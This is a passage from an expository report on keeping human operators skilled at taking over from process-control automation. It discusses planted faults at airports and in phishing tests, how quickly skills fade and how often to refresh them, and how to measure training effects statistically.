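Spells of manual control slow production and may worsen the product. An out-of-practice operator could also upset a process that was running well. She should therefore practise only in calm conditions, with a colleague beside her and the software ready to take back control well before the column reaches an alarm limit. These precautions don't work if an operator can ruin the process faster than the software can rescue it.

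Driverless metros have a similar problem. On lines with no staff on board, computers start and stop the trains and work the doors, but the trains often have manual controls in case the computers fail. The person who has to use them may not have driven for months. A metro could let her practise on an empty train after the last service, on a closed stretch of track where stopping harms nobody. Lines that keep a member of staff on every train, such as London's Docklands Light Railway, already have someone on board who could take a turn at driving. In both cases staff would practise moving a train, but they would still need a simulator to practise dealing with a full train broken down in a tunnel.

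### Planted threats at the airport

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea of planting faults in live work back at least to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it for people who watched radar screens or inspected factory goods. Airports now use it on a large scale to train and test the screeners who search X-ray images of baggage. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear.

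In threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when she suspects a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that she also gets a message if she misses a projected threat. She therefore gets feedback on every projected threat, and missing one endangers nobody.

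In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The X-ray machines added an image of a threat to 2.9 percent of bags. The researchers compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners passed 79 percent of these tests. A screener whose hit rate on projections was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test.

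Projections therefore measure a skill that matters, but it is less clear that they improve it. The average hit rate rose over the four years, but the study had no comparison group of screeners who worked without projections. Buser and colleagues acknowledge that screeners may have become better at detecting threats or may simply have learned to recognise the images. The airport had two collections of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of them every year.

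Some projections are also easy to recognise as fakes. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners judged that 34 percent of the images they rated had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation. Someone who spots a bomb because its edges look wrong is practising a skill that won't help them find a real one. Screeners who only see projected threats may also assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it projected nothing. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests with real items.

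The method suits airports partly because screeners look at so many bags. Each screener saw an average of 345 fake threat images every six months, and Buser and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 to judge one person reasonably fairly. A plant that stages six faults a year can remind its operators to check, but it can't use the results to rank them.

### Planted emails at the hospital

Employers also send employees fake phishing emails, which imitate fraudulent messages that try to get people to click a harmful link. Automatic filters miss some real phishing emails, so employees have to catch those themselves. An employee who clicks a fake link sees a page explaining the mistake and how to avoid it.

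*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial of this method. UC San Diego Health randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of roughly 3,950 and sent them fake emails in eight monthly rounds, using ten different messages. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page when they clicked. Each group's page gave either general advice or advice about the email they had fallen for, with or without interactive questions. The fifth group saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the emails than the untrained group.

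This benefit is real but tiny compared with the differences between emails. About 31 percent of recipients clicked on a message about holiday policy, but only 1.8 percent on one about an Outlook password. A hospital that sent the first in January and the second in August would have seen clicks fall sharply even if it had trained no one. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once.

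The effect was small partly because only people who clicked received any training, about a tenth of the staff in a typical round. Over half the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter led to formal completion. People who completed interactive pages were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish such a page may be more careful to begin with.

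Earlier studies had mixed results. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) lists some in which clicks fell after such training, one in which they stayed the same and others in which they rose. In some of the studies where clicks fell, most participants had not read the training material. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and others in which trained employees did no better than employees who only received an email warning of consequences if they failed again. The fake emails may therefore work mainly by reminding employees that real ones exist.

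*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that organisations that send more fake emails without teaching better may make the problem worse. Fake emails can also cause stress and make people tired of security warnings. UC San Diego Health told employees that the exercises took place and that their results would not affect their jobs. A plant that introduces faults as tests should do the same, and should discuss each fault with the operator during paid time, whether or not she caught it.

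### Would planted faults destroy trust?

Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Threat image projection largely avoids this problem because the artificial threat appears to be in the bag, so a screener who finds it has no reason to think the X-ray machine is faulty. The plant can do something similar by simulating faults that its software isn't meant to detect. For example, it could add a small leak under a pump to the video from a camera that only the operator watches. Spotting such a leak is her job, so finding it need not reduce her trust in the software.

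Operators should mostly practise handling failures of the software itself in the simulator. If the plant also stages some during live work, it should reveal each one straight away and publish the real failures separately. An operator who knows that 11 of the 12 faults the software missed that year were artificial can still judge it by the one real miss. Disclosing staged failures this way answers Bainbridge's objection in principle, but neither the airport study nor the hospital trial measured trust in automation, so the plant should watch for operators who begin to override the software needlessly.

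A planted fault can also do physical harm if the operator responds as she should. For example, if she sees a false outflow reading and cuts the feed to a healthy column, the exercise has disturbed the real process. Whoever runs the exercise therefore has to withdraw the fault as soon as she reports it, before she touches a valve, and cancel the exercise if anything real goes wrong. Planted faults can train her to notice a problem and perhaps to begin diagnosing it, but she has to practise the take-over elsewhere. She also has to treat every fault as real until somebody tells her otherwise, or she may dismiss a real one as another exercise.

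### A short guide to choosing

For each failure on the list, the designer can ask how quickly it does damage, how serious a mistake during live practice would be, and whether the real system can pause. The two-minute boundary below is a rule of thumb.

| Speed of the failure | Cost of a mistake in live practice | Can the real system pause? | Where to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two minutes | Any | Yes or no | A high-fidelity simulator for that one response |
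| Minutes to hours | High | No | A moving model for diagnosis, and accurate controls if the take-over needs exact timing |
| Minutes to hours | High | Yes | The same simulators, with manual spells only while the system is empty or isolated |
| Minutes to hours | Low | Yes or no | Manual spells for handling, and a moving model for the failures |

Planted faults can supplement any row where people have time to notice something, as long as the organisation can withdraw the fault before anyone acts on it.

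The failure at the column takes between half an hour and two hours, and pausing production is expensive. If the software can reliably correct a clumsy adjustment, a mistake in calm conditions does little harm, so the operator can practise on the valves during her shifts. She can then spend the simulator hour meant for valves on a column that is already overfull, which the plant would never let her practise on for real.

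## How often to repeat the exercises

The operator at the column goes to the simulator every spring because a yearly visit is easy to schedule. Whether that is often enough depends on how quickly her skills fade. By the October night, she had gone about seven months without practice, longer than the gap in most experiments on forgetting. Those experiments are still good reason to refresh some of her skills several times a year.

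### Losing access to a skill

According to the psychologist Robert Bjork's New Theory of Disuse, people who stop using a skill keep it in memory but find it harder to retrieve. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, explain that newer memories compete with the old one, and that the surroundings may no longer offer the cues that went with it. Suppose an operator learned to cut the feed before lowering the heat. Since then, she has learned other routines on the same screens, and an update has moved the feed control to a different page. She may eventually remember the old sequence, but not necessarily in the few minutes she has.

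People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, as they should if the theory is right. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of older experiments, cites a 1972 research survey which concluded that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the original number of trials. A refresher can therefore be much shorter than the first course.

Fast relearning doesn't help during an unexpected failure, because the operator has no time for a few practice runs first. Refreshers therefore have to be frequent enough that the first attempt succeeds. Before planned work, operators can practise however long ago they last did the task. For example, if the plant will restart the column by hand on Monday, they can practise the start-up on Friday.

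### What changes the rate

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, list seven influences on retention from a 1998 review by Arthur and others. They are the length of the interval, the kind of task, the training method, differences between people, the amount of overlearning, the conditions in which people recall the skill, and how researchers test it.

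How often to repeat an exercise depends heavily on the kind of task. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) reviews 58 studies, which suggest that people forget a task fastest when it has many steps to carry out in a fixed order and on time. They retain continuous control skills, such as steering, for longer. In one experiment that Gawron describes, people flew a simulated space vehicle from launch to orbit. Their continuous control declined only moderately until three months without practice, but their performance of procedures was much worse after one month and dropped sharply again at four. This fits the airline pilots who could still fly by hand but lost track of where they were in an approach.

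However, people who had learned to run a paint line, with 83 steps and 24 numerical settings, showed no significant loss after 70 days. A 1976 review that Gawron quotes concludes that procedures and continuous control fade alike once researchers take into account how well the task is organised. A sequence is easier to remember if each step follows from the one before. Before paying for more frequent sessions, a plant should therefore check whether it can simplify the procedure or put a checklist next to the screen.

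Better initial training also allows a longer interval between refreshers. According to several of the reviews Gawron cites, the level people reached in training is the best predictor of how well they perform later. The reviews disagree about why. The 1976 review concluded that well-trained people start higher but lose about as much as others. In an experiment with simulated space missions, however, people who had practised 60 times lost twice as much as those who had practised 120 times. Refreshers are still needed eventually, since students with eight hours' practice at following a moving target were no better after two years than students with one hour.

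Operators with higher cognitive ability need refreshers too. In the studies that *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* covers, such people learned more during training, but their knowledge and skills seemed to decline as much as everyone else's.

How much people seem to remember also depends on how closely the test resembles the practice. According to the 1972 survey, training on one specific task gives the best retention of that task, while more general training works better when there is enough of it and the later task is partly unpredictable. An operator who practises with the same stuck gauge every spring may seem to forget very little, although she would struggle with a blocked outlet. The practice equipment may not need to match the real controls as closely. Sixty army trainees learned to operate a missile control station on a working panel, a panel without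 power or a reproduction, and all three groups forgot the same amount. A cheap copy of the controls may be enough for refreshing a fixed procedure.

### The shape of the curve

Two skills can fade by the same amount in a year and still need different training intervals, if one fades steadily and the other fades mostly in the first weeks. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, tried to find how manual control skills fade over time. At Delft University of Technology, they taught 38 beginners to keep the nose and wings of a simulated airliner in line with a constantly moving target. Each beginner flew 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. The researchers then divided them into three groups of 12 or 13, which first came back after two, three or six months.

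By the end of training, the average error was about 1.3 degrees for the nose (pitch) and 1.8 degrees for the wings (roll). When people returned, their errors were larger on average by 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 in roll, so they had lost roughly a twentieth of their gain from training in pitch and an eighth in roll. Wijlens and colleagues attribute the smaller loss in pitch to overlearning, because people had mastered pitch earlier and kept practising it for more runs.

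The group that waited six months did not perform significantly worse than the group that waited two. The researchers conclude that the skill fades quickly at first and then levels off. They had expected the opposite, because people in two earlier flying experiments kept their skill well at first and then lost it at an increasing rate. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between two months and six.

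Older studies found different patterns of skill loss. Gawron describes a study of simulated carrier landings in which naval pilots who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than pilots in current practice, but pilots with a two-year gap did no worse than those with a one-year gap. This suggests that the decline levels off. In another experiment, people kept a complex tracking skill almost intact for fourteen months and then declined. There may be no single curve for skill loss, so a plant should not assume one.

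The Delft experiment also provides limited evidence about refreshers. After two months, five runs, or less than eight minutes of flying, brought people back to their final training level, but after three months five runs were not enough. Wijlens and colleagues take this as slight support for short, frequent sessions. However, at six months, the people who had flown the runs at three months did not perform detectably better than those who had not practised since training. The researchers want to repeat the experiment with at least twice as many people in each group, and with gaps from a few hours to several years.

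### What to do in a refresher

Frank and Kluge compared three kinds of refresher in three studies, each with 80 engineering students. In the first week, the students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated waste-water plant. They had three or four minutes to complete the 13 steps. In the first study, the sequence was always the same. In the second, the last steps depended on which of two temperatures the plant reached. In the third, students had to watch and adjust a tank while carrying out the main sequence.

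A week later, three quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour. One group started the plant four times with the manual in front of them. Another group started it once from memory, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. A third group did exercises on a computer without running the plant, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a sequence. The remaining students had no refresher. In the third week, everyone started the plant from memory, and only the first attempt counted. The table gives the average share of possible mistakes they made.

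| Refresher in the second week | Fixed sequence | Sequence with a branch | Two tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four start-ups with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One start-up from memory | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Exercises without the plant | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

The students without a refresher had made only 11, 25 and 27 percent of the possible mistakes at the end of training. Those figures come from each student's best of four attempts, so the comparison exaggerates how much they forgot, but the loss is still large for two weeks.

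Students who had practised with the manual made the fewest mistakes in all three studies, but the difference between them and the group with the single test was statistically significant only in the second. Taken together, the refreshers reduced mistakes significantly in the first and third studies but not in the second. In the second study, the exercises without the plant were nearly useless. Students who had done them produced an average of less than one litre of purified gas, compared with 160 litres for students who had started the plant once from memory.

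Frank and Kluge included the test because, in many experiments with written material, people who have to recall what they learned remember it better than people who study it again. Psychologists call this the testing effect. It did not appear in this experiment, but the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once, so the result doesn't show that recall is useless. It suggests that a single unaided attempt is a poor substitute for half an hour of practice. A trainer can easily combine the two by letting the operator try once from memory and then practise whatever went wrong.

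Mental exercises seem to maintain knowledge better than they maintain performance. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* reports that after such refreshers people still knew the procedure but had lost some skill in carrying it out. Frank and Kluge mention earlier work of theirs in which carrying out a procedure as a test was more effective than answering questions about it. An operator who can recite the shutdown sequence may therefore still need to practice it at the controls.

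Practising only in calm conditions can also hide weaknesses that appear under stress. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, had 76 students start a simulated plant two weeks after training, with or without a refresher. To put some of them under stress, the researchers first had them do a filmed mock job interview and count backwards in steps of 17 in front of two people who gave no encouragement. The refresher helped overall. Stress did not reduce the plant's output, but it made the students worse at a second task, reporting a tank level every 50 seconds. If the same holds in a control room, an operator with an anxious manager behind her might carry out the procedure but neglect her checks. Some refreshers should therefore include an observer who wants the plant running again.

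Crews also need to practice together. In research described in the 2022 review, teams lost some of their coordination in addition to what each member had forgotten. The review found no studies of refreshers for whole teams doing complex mental work, so there is no tested interval for repeating their training.

### Eight months without practice

Sauer and colleagues tested people after a gap slightly longer than the operator's. The European Space Agency helped fund the work because astronauts on long missions may need skills they have not used for months and have little equipment on board for practice. The researchers trained 25 students and university staff for about six hours on a simulated life-support system much like the one in the Berlin experiments, then tested them for an hour. Eight months later, they retested the 17 who were still available.

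About half the participants had learned procedures for each fault. The others had learned how the parts of the system affect one another, and had to predict what a fault would do. The hardest faults also disabled the usual control panel, so participants had to find an indirect way to keep the cabin safe.

| Measure | After training | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Readings out of range during practised faults | 0.4% of the time | 0.9% |
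| Readings out of range during panel failures | 12.8% of the time | 6.2% |
| Faults that people misdiagnosed at first | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| Time to identify a fault, after training in procedures | 92 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Time to identify a fault, after training in how the system works | 109 seconds | 113 seconds |

People had become worse at controlling the faults they had practised and better at the hardest ones. The rise in wrong diagnoses was small enough to be due to chance. Sauer and colleagues were surprised to find no general decline.

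This is weak evidence that an operator can safely wait eight months. The study was so small that it would probably have missed a moderate loss. Participants also had help that an operator would not get before a real failure at night. They had a three-minute warm-up, a reminder of their tasks and a guide to finding faults. The researchers had also questioned them about the panel failures after the first test, which may have set them thinking about solutions.

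The identification times are more informative. After the gap, people who had learned procedures took 43 percent longer, while those who understood the system were almost as fast as before. The groups had ten and seven people, so the result needs replicating, but it suggests that teaching people how the column works could allow longer intervals between diagnosis exercises. However, people trained this way sometimes took over more of the system by hand than they could manage.

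Frank and Kluge's students forgot a great deal in two weeks, while Sauer and colleagues' participants forgot little in eight months. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The students had to recall 13 steps in a few minutes without help, whereas the other participants could look up what to do and had also received three times as much training. The plant should therefore give the most frequent refreshers on column tasks that the operator must do quickly and from memory.

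### Working out an interval

A plant that has measured how its operators' skills fade can calculate when the next refresher is due. The simplest assumption is that the chance of success falls by the same proportion every month:

P(t) = P₀ · exp(−t/τ)

Here P(t) is the chance that an operator handles the failure correctly t months after practice, and P₀ is her chance immediately after practice. The time constant τ (the Greek letter tau) is larger when forgetting is slower. The refresher is due after T months, when her chance has fallen to Pmin, the lowest the plant will accept. Setting P(T) equal to Pmin and solving for T gives

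T = τ · ln(P₀/Pmin)

The half-life, the time it takes for the chance of success to halve, is easier to think about than the time constant. The time constant is the half-life divided by ln 2 (about 0.693).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 95 percent of operators succeed immediately after practice, the plant requires at least 80 percent, and the half-life is 12 months. Then τ is 17.3 months, ln(0.95/0.80) is 0.172, and T is about three months. With a half-life of 24 months, T is about six months. With the shorter half-life, the operator's chance of success on the October night, seven months after practice, would have been 63 percent, and just before her next spring visit it would have been below 50 percent.

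The interval between refreshers depends heavily on the standard the plant sets. With a half-life of 12 months, requiring 90 percent instead of 80 shortens the interval from three months to less than one. Few plants could run refreshers that often, so a failure for which operators must be that reliable is a strong candidate for an automatic shutdown. Better initial training has a smaller effect, since raising P₀ from 95 to 99 percent extends the interval at the 80 percent standard only from three months to 3.7.

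The answer changes if people forget quickly at first and then level off, as the Delft results suggest. Suppose the chance of success starts at 95 percent and sinks towards 70 percent, with half of the remaining gap disappearing each month:

| Months since practice | Steady forgetting, half-life 12 months | Fast at first, then level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 89.7% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 76.3% |
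| 3 | 79.9% | 73.1% |
| 6 | 67.2% | 70.4% |
| 12 | 47.5% | 70.0% |

On the second curve, operators fall below 80 percent after about six weeks instead of three months. If that curve levelled off at 85 percent, they would never fall below 80, and the plant could space its refreshers much further apart. The level at which operators stop forgetting therefore matters more than how fast they forget in the first weeks.

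A plant that tests its operators only once can easily miscalculate how often they need refreshers. Suppose its operators follow the second curve, and 70.4 percent succeed when tested at six months. If the plant assumes steady forgetting, it will calculate an interval of almost three and a half months, more than twice what is safe. It should test some operators after about a month and others after six, always before the refresher so that they have had no chance to warm up.

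The formula also assumes that every refresher restores the full 95 percent and that people forget at the same rate each time. Repeated practice may slow forgetting, in which case the plant can gradually lengthen the interval. The plant also needs a separate calculation for each skill, since an average of valve handling and diagnosis would not be accurate for either one.

Until the plant has such measurements, it has to rely on judgement. It could split the operator's four simulator hours into two visits, in spring and autumn, each with one full scenario, its debriefing and half an hour on the valves. Every month or two, she could also spend ten minutes on a desktop copy of the controls, practising the few steps she must know by heart. If most operators fail their first run in autumn, the visits are too far apart.

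### How long a critical stance lasts

Almost nothing is known about how long an exercise keeps people checking. The experiments in the 2022 review had gaps of up to three years, averaging 17 weeks, but they tested how well people retained knowledge and skill. The Berlin experiment with 88 students covered only about two hours. Sauer and colleagues' participants looked at the flow meters slightly more often after eight months than before, but a new fault occurred every few minutes, so they had constant reason to look.

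A critical stance might also fade differently from a skill. The operator forgets how to move the valves because she doesn't do it, but she uses the software on every shift and may check it less as it keeps being right. If so, the number of correct reports since the last failure may matter more than the number of months, though nobody has tested this. If checking declined as quickly as the Berlin students' distrust did, after about 20 correct diagnoses, the effect of an exercise would last ten days with software that diagnosed two faults a day and ten years with software that diagnosed two a year.

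The plant can at least track the decline roughly by having its control system record how often each operator opens the two flow readings. If an operator opens them every half hour in April but only once a shift by July, she needs another simulated failure that month, even if she still handles the valves perfectly.

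## Measuring whether the training works

The control system's log can show that the operator at the column still compares the two flow meters, but not why she does it. Her simulator sessions may have kept her careful, or a colleague may have told her about a near miss. To judge the training, the plant has to score what she does when something fails and estimate what she would have done without it.

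### What to count

Suppose 30 operators each work one simulated night shift. The outlet partly blocks and the level gauge sticks, while the status line still reads "column normal". Four other times in each shift, the software does something that looks odd but is correct. The results below are invented.

| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed | Operators who noticed the fault, divided by all who faced it | 24 of 30 (80%) |
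| Time to notice | Minutes from the first independent sign of the fault to the first action or remark that shows she has noticed | Median 14 minutes |
| Correct diagnoses | Operators who named the right cause, divided by all who faced the fault | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Time to intervene | Minutes from the same sign to the first action that limits the damage | Median 18 minutes |
| Quality of intervention | Share of the avoidable harm that she prevented | 0.5 for one operator |
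| Wrongful interventions | Interventions while the software was right, divided by the occasions on which it was right | 6 of 120 (5%) |
| Evidence checked | Necessary readings opened before she accepted the software's output, divided by all the readings needed to verify it | 2 of 3 for one operator (67%) |

The six operators who never noticed the fault have no detection time, but the plant should still include them by counting them as slower than everyone else and reporting the median. If it left them out, a course that turned slow detections into misses would seem to make people faster.

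A correctly computed time can still be misleading. Landman, de Vries and Binsch (2022), in *Retention of military combat lifesaving skills during six months*, tested 40 Dutch soldiers on a mannequin with simulated wounds after a course in emergency first aid. Two months after the course, the soldiers got through the urgent steps 1.2 minutes faster than they had at the end of it, but the share of life-critical actions they performed correctly fell from 83.6 to 79.4 percent. They may have been faster because they skipped steps. A different instructor timed and scored them at two months, which may also explain part of both changes.

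The quality of an intervention is harder to score than its speed because scoring it requires working out what would have happened without the intervention. A simulator makes this possible. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore tunnels and sent it to a new position once, when they thought it needed help. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from that moment and compared the area the robot explored with the area it would have explored without the intervention.

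For the column, the plant can compute quality as

Q = (L₀ − L) / (L₀ − Lref)

Here L₀ is the harm if nobody acts, L is the harm after the operator's intervention, and Lref is the harm after an experienced operator's response. Suppose the surplus liquid reaches 1,200 litres if nobody acts, 800 after the operator cuts the feed, and 400 if an experienced colleague cuts it instead. Then Q is (1,200 − 800)/(1,200 − 400), or 0.5. A score of 0 means her intervention did not reduce the harm, and a negative score means it increased the harm.

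Jiang and colleagues measured when users intervened, counting from the point at which the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. Novices intervened earlier than experienced users, who gave the robot more time to free itself, so a trainer who scored only speed would have ranked the novices higher.

To measure the share of evidence an operator checks, the designer has to list the necessary readings before the test, as the Berlin group did. Without that list, the trainer can only infer complacency from missed faults, and a careless operator who happens to glance at the right meter will look diligent. The trainer should also ask operators what the readings implied, because the Berlin students sometimes opened readings without taking them in.

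### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

A questionnaire costs far less than 30 simulator runs, and some questionnaires are meant to measure complacency directly. One item on a widely used scale from the 1990s is about whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a bank clerk. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) presents a newer scale, with items about monitoring automation when there is a lot of other work to do.

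Merritt and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 475 people recruited online. Answers to the monitoring items had a correlation of −0.42 with complacency in imagined situations, measured by how often respondents said they would check an automated system. That accounts for about 18 percent of the differences between people. More importantly, both sets of answers came from the same people in the same survey, and none of them monitored anything. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that records of actual monitoring, for example from an eye-tracker, would be stronger evidence. Until someone collects that evidence, a plant has no good reason to pass or fail an operator based on her score.

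Trust ratings don't predict behaviour any better, as Wickens warned. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research and again found a low correlation between the two. They also found that when experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. So if a course changes an operator's trust rating, her checking may have changed much less.

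People's views of their own skill have similar limits. Bottenheft, Oprins and colleagues asked helicopter crews about their training in escaping from a submerged aircraft. The crews thought they could wait 18 months before the first refresher and 30 months before the fourth. They may be right, but nobody can tell from their opinion how many would escape after 30 months.

Questionnaires are still useful for explaining a result, because different causes need different remedies. If an operator ignored the meters, she can say whether she trusted the status line, was too busy with the production report, or didn't know the meters were independent of the gauge.

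### Testing before the refresher

Many organisations test people at the end of a refresher, which shows whether they are competent then. Landman and colleagues point out that such tests don't show how much skill people had lost before the refresher. Suppose 60 percent of a plant's operators could handle a stuck gauge when they arrived in spring, and 95 percent could when they left. If the plant tests only at the end, it will record 95 percent every year, although its operators would have been much less prepared for a failure in February.

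The remedy is to test operators when they arrive, before any retraining. The American aviation rules, FAA's *14 CFR Ch. I* (2024), define a "First Look" in which airline crews perform chosen flight tasks before any briefing, training or practice on them in that session. It is meant to find skills that have declined, partly because of the time between sessions. Smith used the same order in an experiment on offshore emergency evacuation. The 36 participants returned after six to nine months, took the test, and were then retrained only in the skills they had lost. Testing first adds little time, since the trainer can skip whatever the operator still does well.

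A plant needs its own figures on skill loss because the published ones are a poor guide. Vlasblom, Pennings and colleagues (2020), in *Competence retention in safety-critical professions*, found 40 studies published since 2010, 39 of them medical and one about aviation. Most showed a decline, but only 23 gave enough data to reconstruct a curve. According to Landman and colleagues, the losses at six months on those curves range from about 30 to 60 percent. The soldiers in their own study lost only about 14 percent of their initial score on critical actions, but their critical errors still rose from 3.4 to 5.8 per scenario. Vlasblom and colleagues call for more research on refresher intervals for complex skills outside medicine.

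### A fair comparison

A test before the refresher shows how well operators perform, but not how much the training contributed. To measure that, the plant needs a comparison group that had no training or a different kind. It can hardly leave half its operators untrained for years, but it can stagger the training. Half the operators do the new failure exercises in spring while the other half take the usual course. Both groups take the same test in autumn, and the second group then does the new exercises.

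The order in which operators receive the training should be random. In the study of combat lifesavers, the army had replaced a classroom course with a more individual one, so Landman and colleagues compared soldiers who had enrolled earlier with those who had enrolled later. The two groups were similar in age and experience, but the change happened during the pandemic, and other things may have changed too. If a plant lets keen operators volunteer for the new exercises, it will find it even harder to separate the effect of the training from the effect of keenness.

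The test should use a failure that neither group has practised. The time since the last practice should match the gap people face at work, which was seven months for the operator on the October night. Taking the test can act as practice, as Frank and Kluge assumed when they used one as a refresher. Testing the same people every month would therefore slow the decline it is meant to measure.

People should not know the details of a test scenario before they take the test. Landman and colleagues kept the required actions the same in every test but changed the story and the cause and location of the wounds, and asked the soldiers not to discuss the scenarios. Afterwards they asked how much each soldier had known in advance. One reported knowing a medium amount before the first test, and a few reported knowing a little before the later ones. A plant can ask the same question and check whether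 its results change when it leaves out the people who knew something in advance.

Scorers should not know which group an operator belongs to, and two of them should score some of the same runs to check whether they agree. For nine of the soldiers, the two instructors' agreement on critical actions was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is acceptable for comparing groups but too low for deciding whether one soldier has passed. Measures that the simulator records automatically, such as the minute at which the feed stopped, avoid this problem.

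### What five controllers could not show

Sound measures are of little use when too few people are tested. For *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (2022), Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone tested five Dutch military controllers on a busy simulated traffic scenario, offered them extra training, and tested them again after two to four months without simulator practice. An instructor scored them out of ten, and the average was 7.0 both times.

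Individual scores changed considerably in both directions, which the average does not show. One controller's score for handling the busy traffic fell from 7 to 5. Another's, who had not dealt with such traffic for 18 months before the first test, rose from 5 to 7 after five training sessions. The paper's abstract reports "no significant differences", but the researchers ran no statistical test because the group was too small.

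The changes in the five people's busy-traffic scores ranged from a fall of two points to a rise of two. By a rough calculation, with that much variation, the average score would have had to drop by nearly three points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A controller who drops from 7 to 4 has failed, so the study could easily have missed a dangerous loss. Yet ten Hove and colleagues conclude that no decay is expected within four months in controllers with at least intermediate experience. That conclusion rests on three people, two of whom had kept working with real traffic.

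The researchers also used an eye-tracker, and counted a flight as detected when the controller's eyes rested on its label for at least 150 milliseconds. They computed the share of flights detected in each 15-second window and how long the controller took to first look at each new flight. These are good definitions, but the tracker lost track of controllers' eyes when they leaned forward or held up a pen. For the controller whose score fell, the share of flights detected dropped from 43 to 35 percent, but the share of usable eye data also dropped, from 90 to 65 percent. We can't tell how much of the drop in detected flights was due to the lost eye data.

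Counting radio instructions was more informative. In the second test, the same controller needed 31 instructions to guide an aircraft down by radar, compared with an average of 16, but the instructor still gave a passing score of 7 for that task. A plant could likewise count valve adjustments, which may show that an operator is struggling before her results do.

### Only one first failure each

A trainer can get only one yes-or-no result from each operator on whether they notice an unexpected failure. After the first test, the operator knows that the software can fail in this way, so a second test would measure whether they notice a failure they already know is possible. The Berlin students became much better at noticing after a single such experience.

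Small numbers of yes-or-no results support only weak claims. Suppose 20 supervisors face a hidden fault and all 20 notice it. If the true rate of noticing were p, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be p²⁰. The lowest rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that gives a chance of 5 percent:

p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

The perfect score therefore shows only that the rate is probably at least 86 percent, so as many as one supervisor in seven might still miss the fault. If 19 of the 20 had noticed, the lower bound would be 78 percent. To show a rate of at least 95 percent, the plant would need to test 59 supervisors with no misses, and to show 99 percent it would need 299.

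Comparing two groups takes even more people. Suppose 20 percent of supervisors with the usual training follow a wrong diagnosis, and the plant hopes that failure exercises will reduce this to 5 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement (statisticians call this 80 percent power), using a two-sided test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The usual approximation for the size of each group is

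n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.20 − 0.05)² ≈ 72.3

The plant needs 73 people per group after rounding up, or 146 in all. The 1.96 comes from the test's 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from its 80 percent power. A more conservative version of the formula, which allows for the small number of errors, gives 88 per group.

Few plants have 146 supervisors. With 30, split into two groups of 15, the chance of detecting the same improvement is about 8 percent. Even if the other group made no errors, the usual-training group would have to make at least five for the difference to be significant on an exact test. A trial this small is likely to detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in errors from 60 to 10 percent, which it would detect about three times in four.

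Several runs from one person give less information than the same number of runs from different people, because a cautious person tends to be cautious in every run. Jiang and colleagues had four runs from each of their 27 participants, and their published figures suggest that the analysis treated the 108 runs as if they came from 108 people. If so, the differences between novices and experienced users are less certain than they look.

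Graded measures are a better way to learn more from each person. Suppose operators differ in the share of evidence they check, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the new exercises raise the average from 60 to 80 percent. Detecting that increase takes about 16 people per group instead of 73. The plant also learns something from operators who succeed by luck. The drawback is that the plant is measuring the habit that should prevent the error instead of the error itself.

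Plants can also pool their results. Five plants with 30 supervisors each have enough people for the larger comparison if they all use the same scenario and randomly assign supervisors to groups within each plant. Testing the same people repeatedly over the years is no substitute for testing more people, because nobody has shown that a person who has already faced one failure will respond to a completely different kind as if it were their first.

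### From the simulator to real failures

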